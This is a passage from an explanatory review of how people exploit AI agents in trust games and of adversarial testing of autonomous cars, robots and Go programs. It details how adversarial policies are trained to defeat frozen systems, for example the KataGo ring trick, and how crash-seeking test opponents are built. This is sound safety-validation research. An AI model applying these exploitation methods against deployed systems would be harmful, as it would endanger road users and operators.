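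The study also can't rule out that people in Japan exploit machines, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in its sample. There is better evidence that the effect was smaller in Japan than in the United States, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Trust game. A company that tests its cars in Phoenix and releases them in Tokyo should therefore measure how people respond in Tokyo.

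### When a person gets the machine's earnings

People might exploit an AI because nobody loses anything when they do. In some of the follow-up experiments, the American participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. But the institution was unnamed, so participants may not have felt that anyone in particular was losing money.

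In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) report a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. When people played only once, they cooperated with the agent about as often as with a human partner. When they played a known number of rounds, they cooperated with the agent less than with a human partner, even though it was playing for a person. They were also more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, which the researchers count as exploitation.

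In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) also paid the machine's earnings to the person it played for. In their games with 2,905 people, an early version of ChatGPT made some decisions for participants. Players whose partner had trusted them could return up to 6 units of money. They returned 2.55 on average to a human and 2.35 to ChatGPT, a much smaller drop than in the American Trust game. Players may have taken less advantage of ChatGPT because a real person received its earnings. But the two games offer different choices, so comparing them can't show how much of the change is due to that person.

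### Mistrust and wrong expectations

Most of what Dvorak and colleagues found looks more like mistrust. In their version of the Trust game, 74% of first players trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% with a human to 49% with ChatGPT. It also fell from 76% to 70% in the Stag Hunt, where a player who expects the partner to cooperate loses money by defecting. Players rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, but ChatGPT cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

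It isn't clear why these players mistrusted the machine when the Americans didn't. They often had to make two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. When they didn't know which kind of partner they had, they behaved much as they did with a human. An unmarked automated car might likewise benefit from being treated much as if a person were driving.

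Merely suspecting that others use AI can have a similar effect. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Kube (2026) found that people contributed less to a shared pot when other group members were allowed to consult an AI, and also expected them to contribute less.

People can also expect a machine to be cleverer than it is. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students in 2024 to choose a number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. The number closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. If everyone reasons this through without limit, everyone chooses zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

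Both models chose 50. Against two players who choose 50, any lower number wins, so most students could misjudge the models and still win. The students also got no results until the end of the experiment. People may keep a mistaken belief for a long time if it does them no harm, but a driver who wrongly expects an automated car to be selfish loses a few seconds at every junction and so has a reason to find out more.

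*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people exploit a machine even when they trust it. In the experiment, 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners and chatting briefly before each round. Some met language-model agents that promised to cooperate and almost always did. People rated these agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet cooperated with them less and broke more promises to them. Agents instructed to balance their own interest with the common interest sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated with them about as often as with humans. The two kinds of agent also talked differently, so the broken promises may not explain why people cooperated more with the second kind.

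### From small stakes to roads and refunds

A second player in the American Trust game could gain an extra 60 cents by defecting and ran no risk. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car might be injured. To see how much guilt matters there, one can add it to the crossing game. Let *g* be the guilt a pedestrian feels after forcing a car to stop, measured in the same units as the benefit *b* of crossing now. With *q* as the chance that the car doesn't stop and *c* as the cost of being hit, stepping out pays when

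q < (b − g) / (b − g + c)

as long as *b* is larger than *g*. Guilt as unpleasant as losing 5 seconds would halve the risk that the pedestrian in the earlier example accepts to save 10 seconds, from about one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. Someone who knew that the car failed to stop once in 10,000 times would wait either way.

For someone who believes the car always stops, *q* is zero and the choice depends only on whether *b* is larger than *g*. A lack of guilt therefore matters most among people who see no danger. It should also matter when the danger really is small, such as when a driver takes an automated car's turn at a stop sign.

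The Trust game is a closer match for many commercial AI agents. A customer who invents a story to get a refund from an AI agent faces no physical danger, and the loss falls on a company, which is much like the institution in the American follow-up. The customer may still fear being caught, which the game leaves out. A customer haggling with an AI shopkeeper may also be able to start a new conversation and try again, while each American participant had only one chance.

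Repetition usually protects people from exploitation, because a partner who has been cheated can refuse to cooperate next time. But a driver who cuts in front of an automated car today will probably meet a different car tomorrow, with the same policy and no memory of the incident. One-shot games resemble traffic in this respect more than they seem to, although they leave out what the driver learns from each encounter. Wang and colleagues used ten rounds with changing partners, which is closer to traffic.

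People's behaviour in longer games also suggests self-interest. Game theory gives a threshold for when players can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that this threshold predicted people's cooperation better when they faced an algorithm that maximised its profits. This fits the idea that people focus more on their own gain when they deal with such a machine, though they might behave differently towards an algorithm that always gives way.

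The games are good evidence that some people will exploit a machine they trust, at least in the United States, but poor evidence of how many will do it on a road, so a tester shouldn't put the drop from 75% to 34% into a traffic simulator. A company's own driving logs would be a better place to look for the motive. If self-interest is the cause, drivers should take short gaps more often when it saves them more time, for instance when they would otherwise wait for a long line of cars. If they care whether a person loses time, they should do it less often in front of a taxi with a visible passenger than in front of an empty one on the same street.

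## Train an opponent against the frozen system

A developer whose car has barely been on the road has no driving logs to search for signs of exploitation. It can instead put the finished software into a simulator, give another agent a reward to pursue, and let that agent practise against the software thousands or millions of times. If the agent finds a way to profit from the system or make it fail, people may find it too.

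An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one frozen opponent fail. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such policies against simulated robots, and most later work follows their procedure.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the system. Use the version and settings that will go on sale, since a weakness can appear or vanish with a small change.
2. Choose the opponent's objective. It can earn points for causing a crash, winning a game, getting a refund or saving time, and this choice largely decides what it finds.
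3. Fix its access and its training budget. Decide what it can see of the system, and how many attempts or how much computing it gets.
4. Train it by reinforcement learning, several times from different random starting points, and keep the most successful version.
5. Report the harm as a curve over training effort, so that a reader can see how much practice each level of harm took.

Freezing the system makes the training much easier. When two agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. When the system keeps a fixed policy π, the opponent can treat it as part of the scenery. If T(s, a, v) gives the next situation after the opponent does *a* and the system does *v* in situation *s*, the opponent faces a world with the simpler rule

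T′(s, a) = T(s, a, π(s))

and any standard method for training a single agent will work. (If π involves chance, so does T′.) Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores for each opponent. They argue that a frozen target is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

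How much access the opponent should have depends on whom it represents. Gleave and colleagues' opponents could only watch how the system acted, roughly as another driver could. Someone who owns a copy of the software can also feed it invented situations and see what it would do. Limiting what the opponent sees doesn't necessarily protect the system. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked teams of agents that the opponent could see only partly. They trained a separate policy for each number of visible agents and switched between them, and this worked in two small pursuit games. They also note that a manufacturer may leave months or years between updates, which gives real opponents a long time to prepare.

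### Why a failed search proves little

Exploitability depends on what a best response would earn against the system. A trained opponent can't earn more than a best response, so its result gives a lower bound on exploitability. Even if the trained opponent loses, there may be a better one that training didn't find.

Playing more test games only measures the trained opponent more precisely. If it loses every one of 1,000 games, the tester can be 95% confident that it wins less than about 0.3% of the time, but knows nothing more about the opponents that training missed.

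The highest harm rate found within a budget can also rise but not fall as the budget grows, so "our red team found no way to cause a collision" means little unless the budget is stated. "Opponents with 20 million steps of practice raised the collision rate from 1 to 4 per million encounters" is more useful, because readers can ask whether real drivers could match that much practice.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

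Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents to beat simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The original robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. The new opponents trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

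To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view, so that it always saw the blocker in a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker from the runner keeps the runner from losing, even though hiding an ordinary blocker makes it do worse. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by confusing the runner, not by getting in its way. Training had found the particular strange positions that made the runner fall, whereas blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

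The method didn't always work. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One robot fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle the kneeling opponent. The opponent won 62% and 45% of its matches against two other robots, less often than ordinary opponents did. Attacks on four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were even less effective. Gleave and colleagues suspect that a system is easier to confuse when the opponent controls more of what the system observes.

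These robots may have had this weakness only because they weren't very good. Go is a good place to check whether stronger systems have it too, because Go programs play far better than any human.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes an opponent's group of stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it in the Go paper discussed earlier under self-play. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of search steps per move, called *visits*, determines how thoroughly it searches. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

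Wang and colleagues' first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass and end the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

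Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and found that the patch had not solved the problem. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

#### The weakness

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary surrounds the ring and then captures all of it at once. An amateur would notice the danger and save the ring in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, when it is too late to save the ring.

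KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses local patterns to assess whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when the group is large. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

The adversary loses to most amateur Go players, and its method is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

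#### From strong average play to safety

A system that beats everyone it normally meets can still have a weakness that a beginner would avoid. This can happen in Go because players can't be ranked so that each one beats everybody below. Professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's strength is real, but it is an average over opponents who weren't trying to find this particular weakness.

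A collision rate from millions of kilometres of ordinary driving is the same kind of average. Even a very low rate is little evidence of how the system would perform against drivers who have searched for a weakness.

Wang and colleagues warn that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Nobody seems to have found the trick by ordinary play, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A system could behave well for three years because nobody has found the trick, then fail every day once somebody posts a video of it. A safety estimate should therefore consider how hard a weakness is to find separately from how hard it is to copy.

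### Repairs, and the opponents that beat them

The obvious repair is to train the system against the opponent that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with their runner, the adversarial blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer handle an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of blocker reduced this problem, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before the repair.

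Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the old one had made it fall without touching it. The researchers see some hope in this because the repair had stopped attacks that relied on confusing the runner, and repeating it might force opponents to use methods that take more skill.

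#### Training against a population

A system trained only against copies of itself, or against one attacker, may have seen too few kinds of opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, therefore trained an agent against many opponents, each starting from a different random network. They alternated between training the opponents against the agent and training the agent against all the opponents. They then froze the agent and attacked it with a new adversary.

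The experiments used two small games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to an adversary that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. An adversary needed nearly twice as many steps to beat an agent trained with a population of 80, though adversaries that kept training did eventually come out ahead on average. With this defence, the developer has to train 81 agents instead of one to roughly double the training an attacker needs.

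Results were more encouraging in the other game, Simple Push. Training against two opponents gave the agent most of the benefit, and new adversaries then had to train at least as long as the agent to do better against it than those opponents had. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which in Simple Push is a handful. If so, a junction where drivers can only wait, go or hesitate might need far fewer opponents than the board game Go, though nobody has shown this for driving.

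They also argue that the drawback can be acceptable when the developer can limit how much an attacker practices, for instance by capping how often anyone may query the system. There is no such limit on how often other road users can interact with a car on a public road.

#### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded to the ring trick by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games at a modest search setting. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

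Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was this same defence, with more than twice as much of the special training. The second was a simulated arms race, with nine rounds of training an adversary and then repairing KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

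| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
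| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level, so none of these wins came from giving it too little search to play well. The transformer program was weaker, but at the setting in the table it played at about the level of the best humans.

The 91% in the top row came from a new weakness. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from taking a stone back. All the other adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that a person could easily explain to a novice how to defend against every version, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle each one separately.

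In rounds five, six and eight of the arms race, the adversary did badly against the version of KataGo it was training against. A tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. The adversary from round nine later beat all of those versions, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck.

The defences helped somewhat. The repaired versions nearly always beat the adversaries they had trained against, and new attacks became harder when KataGo searched deeply. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits reached 4% at 4,096 before its training stalled. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits needed 26% as much computing as the program it attacked.

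In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that attackers currently have the advantage, but that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks. They suggest faster ways of generating attacks, training methods that aim directly at an unexploitable policy, and defences that keep updating while opponents learn.

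#### Later work

More recent research has mostly reduced the compute that attacks need or applied them more widely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a multi-agent policy plays badly. It is faster because it doesn't train an opponent, and it works with any type of agent. A tester could use it to find weak spots before starting a full training run, but someone would still have to work out whether an opponent could steer the system into those situations.

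*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the ring adversary to test a network that combines KataGo's usual architecture with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues mention a similar hybrid that handled ring positions better but still got some wrong. A good result against an existing adversary would be welcome, but it would not distinguish this network from the defences in the table, which all achieved the same.

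*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) uses AI coding agents to revise both attacks and defences over eight generations. The tasks are a 60-metre drive on a clear road and a three-metre walk by a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, countermeasures reversed some of the losses, and some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attacks targeted the new defence itself. The study has only one run per robot, so it can't provide reliable rates.

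The humanoid experiment includes a control that other testers could copy. It runs each attack without any defence and excludes from scoring any that don't disrupt the robot. Otherwise a defence would get credit for surviving attacks that would have failed anyway.

So far, repairs have made attacks harder but have not ruled them out. A developer who claims more than that for a repaired system should be able to show that a newly trained opponent failed to beat it, and how much training that opponent received.

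### Searching for crashes in traffic

Gleave and colleagues avoided driving as a test setting because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative setting. A car that brakes for people who step out will lose time, and it could prevent this entirely only by not braking for them. An assessor testing a car should therefore look at the harm an opponent causes and treat other exploitation as a nuisance.

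Adaptive stress testing applies the procedure to accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on a system that prevents aircraft from colliding. The method needs no knowledge of the system's internals. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would be a good way to compare a software update with the version it replaces.

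Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car followed a modified Intelligent Driver Model that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The opponent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Its reward had three parts:

- 0 when a collision happens
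- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ends without one
- −log(1 + M) for every other step, where M measures how unusual the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors are

The huge penalty makes finding a collision the opponent's top priority, and the small ones make it prefer a collision that requires as little odd behaviour as possible. In the first scenario, reinforcement learning found a collision within 800,000 simulator steps, while an older search method needed about 490 million.

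In one of three scenarios, the search exposed a real fault. The car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, so it had almost no time to react to someone walking briskly off the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian veered into the car. Koren and colleagues say the designer can't tell from those collisions what to improve.

M compares the pedestrians with an assumed model in which people on average keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely for pedestrians who follow σ₀. If people learn to step out in front of the car, a movement that the search treated as very unusual may become common. A tester can account for this by changing the model of normal behaviour and rerunning the search.

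#### Collisions that are nobody's plan

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of search to a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian ran towards the car after it had stopped well before the crosswalk, which hardly any pedestrian would do and no car could prevent.

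They tried two changes to the reward. The first gave a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. The search then returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which one car got too close to the other. The second counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. With this reward, most of the collisions involved a car that had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

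*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) has a similar aim. It rewards attackers when the tested car crashes but deducts points for their own aggressive driving, so that they don't just ram it.

Filtering collisions by blame helps find software faults, but it can remove the cases needed to estimate the effect of adaptation. A driver who cuts in at 15 metres because the automated car always brakes is probably to blame for the resulting crash, and so is a pedestrian who steps out on purpose. A search that discards those collisions would miss the harm that adaptation is most likely to cause. The pedestrian running at a stopped car is irrelevant because nobody gains anything by it, and a test can exclude such cases through the motive it gives the opponent.

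#### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023), is the best-known success of the crash-seeking approach. Crashes are so rare that nearly all of a learning opponent's training data is uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment in which no crash was close and trained only on the rest, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the steps. The opponent then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

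The opponent earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise, and it learned some elaborate manoeuvres. In one, three cars surrounded the tested car and left it no way out. Real drivers who don't know one another wouldn't coordinate like this.

For their main result, Feng and colleagues didn't count such crashes at face value. They used *importance sampling*, which makes rare events common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability that a sequence of manoeuvres x occurs in recorded human traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as

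W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

In a simulation of 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 drives. After the correction, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, about one crash in 6.3 million drives. Reaching a given precision took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. The method also worked with a real car on two test tracks, where the software reacted to virtual traffic. It took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

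This is a big saving, but it only gives a precise value of H(π, σ₀), because P(x) comes from recordings of drivers who haven't adapted to the car. Although the opponents learn, the weights cancel their influence on the final figure.

A tester who has an estimate of how adapted drivers behave can use the same runs to estimate the crash rate with those drivers. Suppose drivers in the recordings take a certain short gap once in 10,000 opportunities, while the test makes them take it once in 10. Each crash that follows gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth. If adapted drivers take the gap once in 1,000 opportunities, the tester can change the weight to one hundredth without running new tests. This works poorly when adapted drivers do things that the test rarely tried, because the estimate then depends on a few runs with very large weights.

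### An opponent that wants to save time

A trained opponent could also provide the estimate of adapted behaviour, if its objective resembles a real driver's. A simple reward would be one point for each second saved, minus a large penalty for a collision. The opponent practises against the frozen car, learns how it reacts, and uses this to shorten its own trip.

The table shows how much the choice matters, using invented numbers for a driver who wants to move in front of the automated car. The last column counts a collision as equal to a million seconds of delay, the figure used earlier for pedestrians.

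| What the driver does | Seconds saved | Collisions per million attempts | Net gain in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in at 15 metres | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cuts in at 8 metres | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Cuts in at 3 metres and brakes hard | −2 | 200,000 | about −200,000 |

An opponent rewarded for crashes chooses the bottom row, and the test then produces 200,000 collisions per million attempts. That rate is a correct lower bound on the worst case, but it is useless as a forecast. An opponent that wants to save time cuts in at 15 metres if it knows the risks. If it thinks the car never fails, it cuts in at 8 metres and causes ten times as many collisions.

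The trained opponent may well end up in the third row, despite its large penalty for collisions. If it tries the 8-metre gap 20,000 times in training, there is an 82% chance that it never crashes there. It would then learn to treat the gap as safe, much as a real driver would after years without an accident, so limited training makes the opponent more realistic in this respect. The tester then needs to measure the collision rate separately, over many more runs than the opponent had in training, or the tester will miss the danger too.

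Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, built an opponent that can slide between the two motives. The tested car keeps a fixed policy, and a nearby car learns against it with the reward

sin(α) × obstruction + cos(α) × efficiency + penalties for collisions and bad driving

When α is 0, the obstruction term disappears and the opponent only tries to get through efficiently. When α is 90 degrees, it earns points only for interfering with the tested car. A single trained network covers the whole range of α at intersections, at merges and on highways. The opponent can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed, so it can't learn a new way of cutting in.

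Guo and colleagues present α as a setting for the difficulty of the test, but it can also describe the opponent's motives. An opponent with a low α resembles the players in Karpus and colleagues' games, who took advantage of a machine because they gained from it. One with a high α is closer to someone who wants to annoy the car or take revenge on it. A tester could report harm at several values of α, and separately at several collision penalties, because people differ in how much they fear a crash.

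One weakness of self-interested opponents is that someone has to choose their reward. Real drivers also care about comfort, habit and what their passengers think, and the experiments with money games suggest that guilt restrains some of them. An opponent without these motives probably exploits the car more often than the average driver would. But the tester can check the opponent against real drivers. If it learns to cut in at 8 metres and drivers in a pilot area leave 12, the tester can raise the collision penalty or add a penalty for rudeness until the distances match, then use the adjusted opponent for situations that the pilot hasn't covered.

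Crash-seeking opponents are still useful for finding software faults and for modelling the few people who do want to cause harm. Their results need a separate line in the report, with an estimate of how many such people the car will meet. If one driver in a million would try the manoeuvre in the bottom row, and one try in five causes a crash, the manoeuvre adds 0.2 collisions per million encounters. Ordinary drivers who cut in at 8 metres whenever they get the chance would add 10 per million.

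## Let every agent learn

An adversary can train against a frozen system indefinitely, but few released systems stay frozen for long. When two competing taxi companies each retrain their cars on last month's driving, each fleet appears in the other's data. Each company has to keep remeasuring its harm rate H(π, σ₁), because every update on either side changes what the other side will do next.

### Non-stationarity

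Suppose an automated car is in situation s and does a, while another driver does b. Let P(s′|s, a, b) be the probability that situation s′ follows. It depends on physics and the layout of the road, so it stays the same. The car doesn't control b, so its own experience is an average over whatever other drivers do at time t:

P_t(s′|s, a) = Σ_b σ_t(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b)

For example, suppose a driver is waiting in a side street, and the car will have to brake hard if the driver pulls out. If 10% of drivers pull out, the chance of hard braking is 10%. If 30% pull out a few months later, the chance is 30%. The car and the road haven't changed, but the car's data from the first month now give the wrong probability.

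Each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning, which is called *non-stationarity*. The usual proofs that a reinforcement-learning method will settle on a good policy assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each outcome. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that this stops being true once the other agents learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's expected score can change even if its own policy and the physical environment don't. Even without these proofs, agents that ignore non-stationarity often do acceptably in practice, though they may never settle, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory.

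#### Matching pennies

A children's game shows how the measurement can go wrong. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins if the coins show the same side, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose they play in stages of 1,000 games, and after each stage both players pick the side that would have won it for them.

| Stage | Matcher shows | Opponent shows | Games won by the matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
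| 1 | Heads | Heads | 100% |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 0% |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | 100% |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | 0% |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | 100% |

Stage 5 repeats stage 1, so the players cycle through the same four stages indefinitely. Someone who tests the matcher will find that it never loses in stage 3 and never wins in stage 4.

The average over a full cycle is 50%, the same as two perfect players would get by choosing at random. But the matcher shows the same side throughout each stage, so anyone who noticed could beat it every time. An average over time can therefore hide a policy that is as exploitable as possible.

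If the players take turns retraining, whoever retrained last wins every game. A developer who always runs the safety test right after updating its own agent would see only wins. Real learners usually change more gradually, as *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes for rock-paper-scissors.

### Cross-play

The easiest way to test agents that learned together is to split them up. The tester trains several groups separately, using the same method but different random seeds. The tester then freezes the agents so that none learn during the test, and mixes the groups so that each agent interacts with some it didn't train with.

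Here is an invented example with three training runs of a two-player game. Each cell is the total score when player 1 comes from the run in the row and player 2 from the run in the column.

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run B | 20 | 32 | 16 |
| Player 1 from run C | 19 | 20 | 28 |

The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and their mean score D is 30. The mean score O of the other six pairs is 19. The share of the score that the agents lose with strangers is

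(D − O) / D = (30 − 19) / 30 = 37%

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced this measure as *joint-policy correlation* in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They found losses of 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% on three maps of Laser Tag, the beam game that Czempin and Gleave also used. The loss grew with the size of the map, as the players could see less of it at once. On the largest map, the mean score fell from 20.15 with training partners to 5.71 with players they had not trained with.

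The losses were only 0.3% in a game where the players collect apples and 2.2% in one where both have to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues think the losses were small because these games require little coordination. Motorway driving in light traffic may be similar, while a narrow street where one of two cars has to back up is probably closer to Laser Tag.

They also trained agents against a mixture of earlier policies, which cut the losses in Laser Tag to between 5.5% and 15%. On the smallest map, these agents scored slightly lower than ordinary agents with their training partners (28.20 against 30.44) but much higher with agents they hadn't trained with (26.63 against 20.03). A developer who looked only at scores among training partners would have picked the ordinary agents.

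#### Using harm as the score

For a safety test, each cell should contain a harm rate, so the formula (D − O)/D needs changing. If cars that trained together have 0.1 collisions per million encounters and cars that trained separately have 1, the formula gives −9, which is hard to interpret. If D is zero, the result is undefined. Reporting both rates and the difference, O − D, is clearer.

These strangers are also about the easiest the agents could meet, since they were trained with the same method, simulator and reward. A large loss is therefore a serious warning, while a small one is only mild reassurance about how the agents would do with cars from another company, and even less about how they would do with people.

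### Partners the system has never met

A *held-out counterpart* is one that the system never trained with. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used both simulated and real people as held-out counterparts in a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both get the same points for each soup.

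Researchers recorded people playing together in each kitchen, then trained one imitation of a human player on half the recordings and a second on the other half. Some agents learned by self-play or in a population of other agents, while others learned by playing with the first imitation. All were then tested with the second imitation, which none had trained with. The self-play and population agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the second imitation. The agents that had trained with the first imitation scored much better with the second.

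Self-play had by then produced programs that beat human champions at Go. Carroll and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between competing and cooperating. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a policy that is safe against a perfect opponent does at least as well when the opponent blunders. When both sides want the same thing, as they mostly do in road traffic, an agent that relies on a perfect partner can end up with the worst result available. In their small example, the agent picks a branch expecting 8 points, the partner makes a mistake, and both get 1.

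#### When people adapt in the system's favour

Sixty people then each played with only one kind of agent. The agents that had trained with a human model did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation.

Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents, while the frozen imitation couldn't. In one kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even if somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In another, the agents would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the person gave way. These observations are informal, but they show that people don't only learn to exploit a machine; they also learn to accommodate it. A test with a frozen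 partner can therefore make a system look worse than it will be once people know how it behaves.

The team's score recovers because the human does all the adjusting, so whether this counts as a success depends on who bears the burden. On a road, residents might similarly learn to stay out of the way of a car that doesn't adjust to them, but visitors who hadn't learned this would still be at risk.

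Later experiments have kept this kitchen as a test bed. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. In the one kitchen with detailed results, only the agent that had trained with deliberately different ways of playing beat the average for people playing with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) presents an agent meant to pick up a partner's habits during play. In its human study, each participant played one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens. This compares first meetings fairly but gives people little time to learn a particular agent's habits.

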